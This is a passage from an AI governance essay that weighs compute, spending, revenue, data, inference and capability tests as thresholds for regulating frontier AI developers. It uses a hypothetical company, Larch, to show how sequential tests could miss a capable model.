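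A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for a $1 billion threshold but less so for one low enough to include Larch, because many more companies would be close to it.

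They have no such answer for dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. If that happens, they think rules for large companies will still be necessary but may not be enough. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and acknowledge that strict controls on who may have powerful models could threaten personal liberty.

Revenue is simpler to audit than research spending but is less closely tied to capability. A company can build a powerful model before it has many customers, as Larch did. Revenue works better for deciding which companies can afford expensive duties, which is how California uses it.

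### Watching data, inference and algorithms

Regulators could also monitor the inputs that a training threshold leaves out. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers whether to track data, total or inference compute, or algorithmic advances, and raises objections to each.

A regulator can count the tokens in a training dataset, but as Heim and Koessler point out, there is no standard measure of their quality. A small, well-chosen dataset can be more useful than a large, poor one, so a token threshold could miss a developer whose main strength is its data.

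Algorithmic advances are harder still, because the most valuable ones may be secret. A law would have to describe in advance which discoveries developers must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would be difficult and that the description could reveal valuable secrets to foreign rivals. A regulator could instead ask companies to report in confidence when they reach a given performance with much less compute. That would cover Larch's researchers, but it depends on Larch reporting honestly and on the regulator having staff who can check its reports.

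Inference is easier to count. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 percent of peak speed, Larch's $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and the total would still exceed 10^26 at a third of that speed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says that a limit on cumulative inference compute would be harder to game than rules based on how companies describe their systems, though it might not track risk.

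For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. A billion answers of 1,000 tokens each therefore take 10^23 FLOP, the same as ten million answers of 100,000 tokens each, but the longer answers give the model much more time to work on a hard problem. A limit on compute per task would distinguish the two cases, but a user could get around it by dividing a large task into smaller ones.

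Ansari's September 2026 study rates 20 other measures regulators could use at the inference stage to monitor how people use models, verify what is running or enforce limits. For 15 of them, at least one major company already uses the technology behind the measure commercially. A high rating means that the technology exists, not that it is ready for use in law. Most of the ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

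These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls outside the model may survive. Larch develops and runs its own models, so a regulator would need independent evidence, perhaps from the cloud company that rents chips to it. Checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than checking a training run.

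### Compute as the first of several tests

No single measure is accurate, cheap and available early. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as only a moderate guide to risk, but say it is easy to measure, hard to evade and easy for outsiders to verify. They rate capability tests as a better guide to risk, but easier to evade and harder to verify. They therefore argue for using compute to decide which models to test, then using the results to decide which safeguards those models need.

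*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats compute and capability thresholds as serving different purposes. But there is no scientific consensus on compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* finds that some researchers support them, others reject them, and others would use them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

Testing in sequence can miss a company like Larch. If the first step requires 10^25 FLOP, Larch never reaches the capability test that would reveal what its model can do. Adding a revenue requirement doesn't help, because a law that requires both high compute and high revenue covers fewer companies than one that requires either. Heim and Koessler argue that most rules for AI shouldn't depend on training compute, so other laws would still apply to Larch. But those laws may not require anyone to test its model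 for dangerous abilities.

One solution is a lower first threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, Larch would have to notify the regulator and take the test. The regulator would also have to handle more models, since Kumar and Manning's data include 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023, compared with 4 above 10^25. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4 million at the rental price used above, so the duties at this stage would have to be light, such as a short form and a standard test.

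The other solution is a law that requires testing if a developer passes either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold, and lets the regulator add other models based on benchmark results or reported incidents. A $250 million spending threshold would include Larch however it accounted for its agents. The regulator would still need the power to add smaller developers, since one that distilled a stronger model might spend far less than Larch and produce a model with similar abilities.
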